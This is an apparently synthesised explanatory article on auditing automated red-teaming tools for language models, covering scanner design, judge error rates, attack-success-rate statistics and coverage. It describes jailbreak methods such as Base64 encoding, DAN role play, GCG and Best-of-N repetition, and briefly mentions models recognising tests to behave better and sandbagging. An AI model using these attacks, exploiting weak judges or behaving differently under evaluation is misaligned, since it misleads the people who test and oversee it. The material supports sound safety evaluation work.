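# Auditing the Tools That Red-Team Language Models

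## What an automated red-teaming tool does, and what a clean report claims

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, with its owner's consent, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. The term comes from warfare and spread to computer security, then to language models. For language models, it usually means trying to get a model to produce something its makers or operators do not want, such as malware, abuse or a customer's private data. At first people did this by hand, using methods they picked up on Twitter and Discord, according to *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024). Because manual testing is slow and hard to repeat, developers have since 2023 written programs that send a model hundreds or thousands of hostile prompts, mark the responses, and print a table of how often the model failed.

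Companies can act on such tables automatically. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a risk score from 0 to 10, computed from severity, probability and impact, and recommend it for setting "deployment gates", the automatic checks that a new version of a product must pass before release. A version with a low score can then be released without anyone having read a single conversation. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the tool would have found important failures if there were any.

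### One scan from start to finish

Suppose a shop builds an assistant for its website from a commercial language model, hidden instructions (the system prompt), a filter on incoming and outgoing text, and a tool for looking up orders. Before launch, someone tests the assistant with garak, a free *scanner* that NVIDIA maintains. A scanner is a program that sends adversarial prompts to a language model and reports which ones succeeded.

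The operator first has to pick the *target*, which is the model or application under test, including its system prompt, filters and tools. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the program can test anything from a bare model to a full application, and the choice changes what a result covers. A scan of the bare model leaves out the shop's filter and its order tool. Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a podcast episode about Microsoft's scanner, recommends testing through the same screens that customers use, because a tester who goes straight to the endpoint may probe the wrong version of the model or miss faults in the code that joins the parts.

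A *probe* is one adversarial prompt or scripted conversation, and a probe suite is a collection of them. NVIDIA uses the word for a program module that may send many prompts, so its count of "more than 190 probes" is not a count of prompts. Many probes are fixed text. One family encodes a forbidden request in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, because the filter might miss it and the model might still decode it. Another family, DAN ("do anything now"), consists of instructions to play a character with no rules. The scanner can also vary a prompt before sending it, for example by paraphrasing or translating it.

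Derczynski and colleagues concede that a fixed list of attacks makes an audit brittle and covers little of what a user could type. Their remedy is a second language model that writes attacks during the scan. They trained GPT-2, a small and old model, on the human side of conversations in which a chatbot had ended up producing something toxic. This attacker model reads each answer from the target and writes the next message. In conversations of five exchanges, it drew toxic text from every model they measured, at rates from 1.0 percent for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 percent for OPT 6.7B. They could not get full results for Cohere's models because Cohere's interface rejected the attacker's messages as too toxic, so how the models would have answered those messages is unknown.

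The target's responses then go to the *judge*, the part of a scanner that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The simplest judges match strings. For the DAN probes, garak looks for phrases such as "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken" in the answer. This can flag a refusal to enter Developer Mode and miss a response that provides the malware without announcing a jailbreak. String matching is more reliable for catching recommendations of software packages that don't exist, because garak can look up each name in the public repository. Such recommendations are dangerous because an attacker could register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code. Other judges are classifiers, small models that score a text for a property such as toxicity and count anything above 0.5 as a failure.

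A third option is to have a general language model judge the response. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests against a target directly. It found AI judges in more than half of the evaluation tools. None of the tools had explicit features for human scoring.

Finally, the tool writes a report. garak's includes a full log of every prompt, response and verdict, a "hit log" of only the attempts that the judge marked as failures, and a summary page. The main number in such reports is usually the *attack success rate*, the share of attack goals that the judge marks as achieved within a stated number of tries. The number of tries can greatly affect this rate. Suppose a scanner tries each of 100 goals five times, and for 20 of the goals exactly one try works. The attack success rate is 20 percent if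 counted by goal, but 4 percent (20 out of 500) if counted by response.

garak prints the complement, the responses that seemed acceptable. A row that ends in 840/840 is a clean row, with an attack success rate of zero. It also looks like more testing than it is. garak collects five responses per prompt by default, so 840 responses come from 168 prompts, and under the default of ten that NVIDIA documented in 2024 they would have come from 84.

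### The main tools

garak stood at version 0.18.0 in early December 2026. CSET calls it a prototypical "benchmark-style" tool, with a static dataset and a focus on prompt injection, meaning text that tricks a model into disregarding its earlier instructions. Its makers would object. NVIDIA lists adaptive probes next to the static ones, and Derczynski and colleagues think it "pointless" to treat garak results as a benchmark, since every user configures the run differently and the purpose is exploration.

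PyRIT comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team. Siska, Bryan and colleagues (2024) present it as a framework for red teamers to find new harms and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) in text, images and sound. Version 1.2.1 of *PyRIT* includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for manual work, and attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation.

Promptfoo is a general tool for testing prompts and applications. It includes a red-teaming scanner, whose Hydra strategy adapts to the target's answers. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and remains open source. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software packages, lists version 0.121.13, dated 28 May 2026.

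Giskard is a Python library for testing agents, which are models that take actions through tools. Its scanner is an optional package, and the software directory Enterprise DNA dates its version 1.0.2 to 16 November 2026. Giskard (2026) announced the rebuilt library in April and promised a scan with both single prompts and longer conversations, sorted by the risk categories of OWASP, a security organisation.

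CyberSecEval, a suite of benchmarks from Meta now in its fourth edition, has a wider purpose than the other four. Some of its tests attack the model with prompt injections. Others measure how readily the model helps with a cyberattack, how often it writes insecure code, and how often it refuses a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

### Finding a failure and finding none

Suppose the shop's scan reports one failure, in which the assistant gave out another customer's address. Anyone can check this by reading the prompt and response in the log, which takes a minute, and sending the prompt again. They can also see whether the judge was wrong. Some failures are harder to check. It takes a chemist to say whether a recipe would work, for example, and the model may not give the same answer twice. Even then, the dispute is about one piece of text that everyone can read.

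Now suppose the scan reports no failures. The hit log is empty, and the full log contains thousands of apparently uneventful transcripts. A patient reader could go through them all and confirm that the judge missed nothing. But while one failure is enough to prove that a weakness exists, no number of harmless transcripts can rule one out, because a claim about the assistant's safety also has to cover the prompts that the scanner never sent.

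Suppose two scanners each send 1,000 prompts to the shop's assistant and report zero failures. One used long, adaptive conversations written to extract customer data, while the other sent 1,000 variations of "good morning". Their attack success rates are identical, so a manager who sees only the summary cannot tell the scans apart.

Garak's own manual describes a run much like the scanner that only sends greetings. To help developers test a new connection to a model, NVIDIA suggests combining a blank probe, which sends an empty prompt, with a detector named "always.Pass". Such a run should come back clean whatever the model is like. For developers of new probes, NVIDIA suggests a blank target that returns empty text, again with always.Pass. Nobody would mistake these runs for audits, since the log lists the components. But they show that a report of zero failures can come from a robust target,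 weak probes, a judge that passes everything, or a target that was not answering. The last can happen without dummy components. Since a change in January 2025, recorded in *github promptfoo/promptfoo 0.103.12*, Promptfoo does not count an empty response as a failure in red-team runs. That is sensible for a model that refuses by staying silent, but a broken connection that returns empty text could also pass.

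Published tables also include zero success rates based on very few trials. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation of Meta's suite for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, includes a test in which the model tries to talk a simulated victim into a phishing scam. In an April 2026 run, three of five models had a success rate of 0.0 percent, but each model had held only three conversations, to save money. The three models with no successes also had higher average marks for persuasion, rapport and argument than the two that succeeded once, the reverse of what one would expect from a meaningful score. Inspect Evals warns that the result is especially noisy, but the percentage alone doesn't show this.

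### What a reader of a clean report has to accept

A clean report means only that this judge marked none of these responses as a failure. To conclude that the assistant is safe to launch, the reader has to accept five more things.

A clean report also depends on the judge model having scored the responses correctly. Researchers can measure its errors of judgement against human labels, but the software that records its verdicts can also fail. Ten days after the April run, Inspect Evals corrected three scorers, including the one for phishing. When the judge model had wrapped its verdict in extra formatting or an introductory sentence, the program could not read it and silently recorded zero or "False". On a phishing test, a zero makes the model look harmless. CSET found no discussion of the reliability of AI judges in the documentation of any tool it surveyed.

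Even a perfect judge can evaluate only the responses that the probes elicited, so a clean report covers only the risks those probes tested. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank gives them lockpicks and rope, it learns about its locks but little about whether someone could talk an employee into opening the door. Similarly, testing whether an outsider can trick an AI office assistant into emailing secrets is a poor way to find out whether the assistant might destroy the company's systems with no attacker involved.

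A fixed set of test prompts also goes out of date, because operators update models while they are in use, sometimes from one day to the next, and attackers change their methods in response. Derczynski and colleagues describe this as a kind of rot, in which scores on the set keep rising while less of it resembles real use. A clean result may then mostly show that developers have fixed old problems.

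The target must also not have learned the test. The GPT-2 attacker was trained on red-teaming conversations that Anthropic released, and other developers have used the same conversations to train models not to repeat the failures in them. The tool's makers admit that many targets have probably already seen this material as examples of what to avoid. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

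Finally, the toolmaker must have had no reason to overlook failures. OpenAI owns Promptfoo, which scans OpenAI's models among others, and Meta has applied its CyberSecEval benchmarks to its own Llama 4.

Strength in one of these places does not make up for weakness in another. An excellent judge, for example, is no use if the test prompts are all greetings. If a reader gives each of the five an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all hold is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. The remaining 41 percent is the probability that the zero gives no good reason to think the assistant safe, not the probability that the assistant is unsafe. Toolmakers acknowledge that their tools have limits. Agentic Security's *Agentic LLM vulnerability scanner*, a smaller open-source tool, carries a notice that it cannot guarantee protection against all threats, and Derczynski and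 colleagues write that garak "cannot offer comprehensive answers" and should support human assessment.

### Why ordinary software is easier to scan

Scanners for ordinary software cannot prove the absence of flaws either, but their task is easier because they can check against a list of known flaws. On 31 March 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) received an entry for a flaw in Giskard's library for building agents. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Giskard-Agents package* (2026) explSettings that one function treated incoming text as a template that can contain code, so a developer who passed a customer's message to it would let the customer run programs on the developer's machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-34172* (2026) gives the flaw a number and lists the affected versions and the versions that fix it, 0.3.4 and 1.0.2b1. A software scanner only has to compare the installed version with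 that entry.

Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in software packages, lists version 0.121.3 of Promptfoo as having "no known security issues" on its page *promptfoo vulnerabilities*. The page also lists one past vulnerability, which does not affect that version. This clean result has a definite meaning because the word "known" limits the claim to a catalogue that other people can consult. If Snyk had overlooked an entry, they could point to it.

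Language models also have vulnerability catalogues, but an entry such as "prompt injection" describes a type of weakness, with no version number and no patch that eliminates it. garak tags its probes with categories from two of these catalogues, OWASP's top ten risks for language models and the AI Vulnerability Database. Derczynski and colleagues call the vulnerabilities of language models an open class, meaning that nobody can know all of them, even for a single model.

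Part of the reason is that a chatbot accepts any text, so a tool cannot try every input. Derczynski and colleagues liken garak to Nmap, a program that finds the services running on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies, but Nmap can try all 65,536 of a computer's numbered TCP ports. The other difficulty is that what counts as a failure depends on what the operator wants. Swearing is a fault in a children's tutor but may be part of the job in a tool for novelists. Derczynski and colleagues hold that where no policy exists for a model, there is no failure mode.

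An auditor can check a software scanner by installing a version of Giskard's library older than 0.3.4 and seeing whether the scanner flags it. To run the same check on garak or PyRIT, the auditor first needs a model with an undisputed flaw.

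## Whether the judge counts successes correctly

The judge is the easiest part of a scanner to check, because people can label a sample of logged responses and compare their labels with the judge's. Researchers have done this several times since 2024 and have often found errors large enough to change a scan's apparent results.

A positive here is a successful attack, which means a failure of the target. A false positive is a harmless response that the judge counts as a success, and a false negative is a real success that it misses. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are real successes.

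Suppose the shop's scan collects 1,000 responses, of which 50 are real failures of the assistant. The judge catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so its TPR is 80 percent and its FPR is 10 percent. The report then shows an attack success rate of 13.5 percent instead of the true 5 percent, and only 40 of the 135 flagged responses are real failures, a precision of 30 percent. Harmless responses usually far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low FPR can produce more false alarms than real findings.

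### The judges built into scanners

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval as they stood in the second half of 2024. The Fujitsu team used about 5,000 prompts against four targets (Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o) and labelled 1,045 responses by hand. The judges in all four scanners made notable errors. Garak's were the worst, misclassifying up to 37 percent of attacks. For one group of garak's attacks on Command R, the margin of error (26.4 percent) exceeded the reported success rate (23 percent).

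Several errors came from string matching. One of Giskard's judges treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a response in which the model said it was willing to make unethical content. A garak judge searched for "ANTI-DAN:" and passed a response that began "ANTI-DAN here!" because the colon was missing.

Model judges made less mechanical errors. One prompt asked the target for two answers, a normal one and a jailbroken one. The target refused in the first and explained how to hide one's tracks online in the second. PyRIT's judge identified the harmful part but classified the whole response as a refusal because part of it was one. Giskard uses a language model to write requirements for a safe answer, and in one test these included a way for users to report problems. The target correctly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, but the judge marked the refusal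 as a failure.

In the case of the missing colon, the rest of the response promised to help "with the utmost caution and safety in mind", which harms nobody. The response counts as a success for the attacker only if playing the character is enough.

Error rates in ordinary use may be higher than reported, because Brokman and colleagues left out responses with an ambiguous outcome, which are presumably the hardest to judge. Some of the lowest error margins also look like misprints. For garak's gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to find text that breaks it, the margins run from 0.05 to 0.2 percent. But the team labelled only 60 responses to these attacks, so a single mistake would be 1.7 percent. If someone added percent signs to fractions, the real margins are 5 to 20 percent. Several of PyRIT's margins are just as small, which weakens the finding that PyRIT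 had the most reliable judge.

These versions are long out of date. The same group's follow-up, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), covers only garak, in version 0.13.2. The group ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three newer models and scored the 23,000 responses twice, once with garak's own judges, most of which match strings or patterns, and once with the language model Grok 4.1. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5 percent of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

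To assess which was right when garak's judges and Grok disagreed, the team used another model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. In the 22 disputed categories, garak's judges matched the reference 72 percent of the time and Grok matched it 89 percent of the time. Garak's judge matched it only 21 percent of the time for malware requests and 2 percent for a category called Misleading. But garak's judges beat Grok in four categories. In Leak Replay, which tests whether a model reproduces text from its training data, garak scored 88 percent and Grok 79 percent. String matching suits this test because there is a known text to match. Replacing all of garak's judges with Grok added $5.25 to the cost of a scan. Replacing only 17 of them cost less and was slightly more accurate.

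The reference, GPT-5.2, also makes errors. It matched one researcher's labels on 93 percent of a sample of 200 responses, so a judge that always agreed with that researcher would have scored only about 93 percent. Grok's 89 percent may therefore be better than it seems. But any mistakes Grok shares with GPT-5.2 count as correct answers.

### What counts as a success

Some disagreements come from different definitions of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Five of the 76 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

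The team then applied eight judges from this literature to the same responses, which came from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small, old models. Each model received 520 harmful requests altered by an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which computes a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses and counted 48 successes.

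One judge counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier are models trained to recognise harmful output, and OpenAI Moderation is a content filter. The other four judges are GPT-4o with different prompts, some of which state criteria for harm. Wan and colleagues counted the errors reported below, and the percentages are calculated from their counts.

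| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | TPR | Precision | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 60% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 69% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 82% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 22% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 67% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 79% | 76% | 4.8% |
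| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 7 | 24 | 85% | 63% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 9 | 8 | 81% | 83% | 4.5% |

GPT-4o, using a scale of 1 to 5, reported a success rate of 4.6 percent, the same rate as in the human labels. The rates matched because it missed 16 real successes and raised 16 false alarms, which canceled out. A scan can therefore report the right success rate even when a third of the entries in its hit log are wrong.

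Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. OpenAI Moderation classified 92 percent of the responses correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have classified 95 percent correctly.

The choice of judge could also decide which model looked safer. Human labels gave similar success rates, 4.2 percent for Llama 2 and 5.0 percent for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2 at 4.4 percent and Llama 3 at 1.9 percent. It caught 17 of the 22 real successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3, mostly because it did not count answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews, as successes. OpenAI Moderation gave the opposite ranking, with 3.5 percent for Llama 2 and 7.7 percent for Llama 3. It reads the response without the request, and it flagged many of Llama 3's refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the OpenAI Moderation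 gap remained statistically significant after the team allowed for the number of comparisons.

Large differences between attacks depended less on the choice of judge. Another attack, which disables refusal by altering the model's internals, had a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG's under all eight judges.

A judge that gives a score also needs a cutoff for what counts as a success. Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6 percent when they counted scores of 3 or more on a scale of 1 to 5, but 1.3 percent when they counted only scores of 5, as some papers do.

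The human labels also depend on how success is defined. For weapons and hacking, the annotator counted any response that agreed and gave steps, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the annotator counted only responses that could cause harm. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with a story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, but the HarmBench classifier did not flag it. Only one person labeled the responses, and a second annotator might well have disagreed with some of the 48 successes.

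A judge that detects compliance perfectly still gives a misleading score if complying does no harm. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found among them a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked the ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, and judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one, was borderline for seven, and clearly would not for two. Many asked only whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as write campaign materials for particular groups, so a model that answered "yes" without writing any might count as a failure.

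### Difficult responses and panels of judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five attacks and compared them with the verdicts of four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Accuracy also depended on the target model. For harmful requests sent without disguise, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 58 percent of Gemma 27B's.

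These figures do not describe an ordinary scan, because people labelled only the responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers screened the responses to save money, since most attacks end in a plain refusal, but this also removed the easy cases. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are refusals that any judge would recognise. StrongREJECT flags the other 100, half of them wrongly, and a second judge can only guess on these. The second judge is then 50 percent accurate on the labelled responses and 95 percent accurate on all 1,000. The screening also removed any real successes that StrongREJECT had missed, so nobody knows how many there were.

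The labels do show that StrongREJECT counted many failed attacks as successes. People rated 1,437 of the flagged responses in the sample (22 percent) as harmful and 5,205 (78 percent) as harmless. The paper's text swaps these two percentages.

The researchers therefore multiply each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved an attack called Best-of-N from first place to last. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of a prompt, up to 10,000 times, and succeeds if the judge flags any of the responses. With so many tries, it exploits the judge's errors as well as the target model's weaknesses.

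Multiplying the measured success rate by precision removes the false alarms but does not restore the successes that the judge missed. In the shop's scan, 13.5 percent times a precision of 30 percent gives 4 percent. Dividing that by the TPR of 80 percent gives the true rate of 5 percent. Precision also changes with the number of real successes. If the shop's assistant had failed 500 times in 1,000 instead of 50, the same judge would have caught 400 failures and raised 50 false alarms, and its precision would have been 89 percent instead of 30. A precision measured on one attack can therefore be badly wrong for another, even if the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same.

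*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22 percent of flagged responses are real and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is real is 92 percent. But responses to the same request tend to be similar, so the judge may make the same mistake on all of them.

A panel of judges has the same problem. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote will be right about 90 percent of the time when their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80 percent when they all make the same mistakes. Erez and colleagues tried a panel of GPT-4o (85 percent accurate), Phi-4 (82 percent) and Grok 4.1 (89.3 percent). If their mistakes had been unrelated, the majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 88.1 percent of the time, slightly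 less than Grok alone.

The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0, when the judges split evenly, to 1, when they were unanimous. For some requests, average agreement was close to 1 even though the judges were consistently wrong. The researchers also measured one judge's accuracy on the responses that the other three had all got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were independent, its accuracy would have been the same as usual, but it was considerably lower, in one case 17 percent. Unanimity among such judges is weak evidence that they are right, although a split vote is still a useful sign that a person should read the response.

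Another option is to drop the requests that are hard to judge. The researchers raised average accuracy to 70 percent by keeping only the 41 most reliably judged of their 100 requests. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but the test no longer covers the harms that are hardest to recognise.

### When two success rates can be compared

People often use success rates to compare models, or to argue that a new attack is better than an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set two conditions for such comparisons. The two rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They draw an analogy to medical trials, where nobody would call a new drug better because more patients were alive after two years on it than after three years on the old one.

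Red-teaming papers have compared attacks that were allowed different numbers of responses per request. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 89 percent against Llama 2 13B, while GCG had 31 percent. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as temperature, which makes the choice more or less random. The researchers collected eight responses with each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful one, and the judge evaluated only that response. For GCG, they collected only one response per request.

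If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of K independent tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 1 percent and K is 392, the chance of at least one success is 98 percent. An attack that almost never works can have a nearly perfect success rate if it gets enough tries, so comparing 89 percent with 31 percent shows very little about which attack is better.

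To see how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses per request at every setting. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. Both can happen because the same average can come from different patterns. If one request in five always works and the rest never do, only 20 percent of requests succeed at least once in 49 tries, whereas almost all of them do if each request works one time in five. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests, but they also gave some requests that otherwise never worked a small chance, which is enough to produce a success over many tries.

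Repetition alone is therefore a strong attack. The Microsoft team sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got a success rate of 83 percent. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88 percent on the same model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak that gets 50 tries should at least have to beat 50 plain repetitions.

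The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a target never does anything harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of its responses. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 392 tries is again 98 percent, so the reported success rate would be 98 percent even though the target is safe.

Even with the same number of tries and the same judge, a comparison can fail. Let α be the true success rate when each goal gets one try. The judge flags a share TPR of the real successes and a share FPR of everything else, so the success rate that a scan reports on average, E(ASR), is

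E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time. The judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. On system A, its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the expected measured success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. On system B, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, so the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. System B looks clearly less safe, but only because the judge is more likely to flag its responses. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the judge raises more false alarms on system B but misses fewer successes.

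A judge's error rate can depend on which model is being attacked. Two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. In another experiment, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24 percent against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64 and 36 percent. Some judges also favour their own developer's models. Jailbreak papers nevertheless rarely report a judge's error rates separately for each target model.

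### Correcting a measured rate

Someone who knows the judge's error rates can run the formula backwards and recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. For system B, it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results.

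*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted this correction to language models. People label a sample of responses that the judge has also scored, to estimate the TPR and FPR. Because the sample is limited, the corrected rate needs a margin of error that covers the labelling as well as the scan. If people label 100 real successes and 100 harmless responses from system B, the paper's formula puts the true rate at 50 percent, give or take about 9 percentage points, even if the scan collects millions of responses. Finding 100 real successes can take a lot of reading, since Wan and colleagues found only 48 in 1,040 responses.

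The correction does not work if the TPR and FPR are equal, because it divides by their difference, which is then zero. Such a judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about how many responses are harmful. When the two rates are close, the result is unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.50, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

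The formula can also produce impossible rates. If a scan reports a success rate of 5 percent and the judge's FPR is 8 percent, the corrected rate is negative. This can happen by chance when the true rate is near zero, or because the FPR estimate is wrong. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignment, cuts corrected rates off at 0 and 1 and presents them only as a check on the main results. Using them only as a check seems wise, because changing a negative rate to zero hides a possible sign that the FPR estimate is wrong.

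A more common danger is borrowing error rates from another target. Suppose an auditor measures the judge's TPR and FPR on system A and uses them to correct the success rates of both systems. System A's corrected rate is 50 percent, which is right, but system B's is (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73 percent. The correction widens the gap between two equally safe systems from 14 points to 23.

Wan and colleagues' data contain a worse case. Across both models, OpenAI Moderation had a true positive rate of 27 percent and a false positive rate of 4.5 percent. Correcting with these pooled rates gives success rates of about minus 5 percent for Llama 2 and 14 percent for Llama 3, while the human labels give 4.2 and 5.0 percent. The pooled false positive rate doesn't reflect how unevenly the false alarms were split, with 34 of the 45 on Llama 3.

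The correction can handle a change in how common successes are. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased if successes make up half of the labelled sample but only one in a hundred responses in the scan, as long as the judge treats each class of response the same way in both. A new attack that makes the target write in an unusual style may break that condition, and then the auditor needs new labels. The formula applies to single tries, so for a best-of-392 attack the auditor would have to measure how often the judge is wrong about a whole set of 392 responses.

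Finally, the correction does nothing for a scan that reports zero. If the judge never raises false alarms, the formula divides zero by the TPR, and the answer is zero whether the judge catches 90 percent of successes or 20 percent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure in customer-transaction agents, and concludes that a rate of 0 percent from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people have labelled responses independently. Those labels have to include responses that the judge passed, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not have people read because doing so would have used up its budget.

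## What coverage is a fraction of

Whether a scanner sends the right probes is a matter of coverage, the share of some defined set of risks, techniques or requirements that a suite exercises:

coverage = (items on the list that the suite exercises) / (all items on the list).

Coverage is the fraction of items on a list that a tool exercises, so someone has to write the list and decide what counts as exercising an item, such as a single probe or a successful attack. If a vendor promises "good coverage" without naming the list, a buyer can't check the promise.

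Researchers have measured coverage against five kinds of list. The first contains harm categories, which sort probes by what the attacker asks for, such as malware or advice on self-harm. The second contains attack techniques, which sort probes by how the attacker asks, such as through role play or in Base64. The third combines the two, pairing an attacker's goal with a technique in each item. The fourth contains the requirements that a particular system has to meet, or the claims that its maker has published about it. The fifth contains the model's artificial neurons, the small computing units that an input may or may not activate.

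### Five scores for ten probes

Suppose the shop tests its assistant with ten probes. All ten use the DAN role play, and each asks for something in a different one of the shop's ten harm categories, which include malware, weapons and privacy violations. The shop also lists eight techniques: role play, encoding, foreign languages, false claims of authority, fake system messages, splitting a request into innocent parts, gradual escalation, and commands hidden in a document. Its five requirements are that the assistant refuse harmful requests, keep each customer's data from other customers, issue no refunds without approval, invent no discounts, and hand over to a person when a customer asks.

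| List | Items that the ten probes exercise | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Attack techniques | 1 of 8 | 13% |
| Pairs of goal and technique (the 24-cell grid described below) | 1 of 24 | 4% |
| The shop's requirements | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| The model's neurons | Unknown, because the model's maker keeps them private | – |

The privacy probe is a question about how to find a stranger's home address. It belongs to the right category, but it doesn't test whether the assistant will look up someone else's order.

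Adding probes doesn't necessarily increase coverage of any of these lists. If a program rewrites each probe in 100 ways, the suite grows to 1,000 probes and every percentage stays the same. The rewrites may still find new failures, because a model that refuses one wording sometimes accepts another, but they only test more thoroughly what the suite already covered. Ten other probes could all ask for another customer's address and use all eight techniques between them. They would cover 10 percent of the harm categories, 100 percent of the techniques and, again, 20 percent of the requirements.

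### Harms and techniques

A list of harm categories contains only the harms that its writers thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 170 (81 percent) test only known risks defined in advance. Another 33 look for new examples of risks that people already anticipate, and two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. Only 34 percent of the benchmarks list the risks they leave out.

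Counting categories also treats them as equally important. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Yu and colleagues estimated that about 5.9 percent of queries involved sexual content and 0.05 percent involved self-harm. A suite that omits either category loses the same share of coverage, even though sexual content is more than a hundred times as common and self-harm may be far more dangerous.

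Full coverage is easy to reach when the list of categories is short. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six threat categories, including data theft, misuse of tools and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). It counts a category as covered if an automated detector scores at least one response above a threshold. The paper's tool reached full coverage on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with 47 validated vulnerabilities, though six would have been enough if each fell in a different category. Without validation, false alarms alone could produce full coverage, because even a detector that is rarely wrong will make a mistake in every category if the tool sends enough probes.

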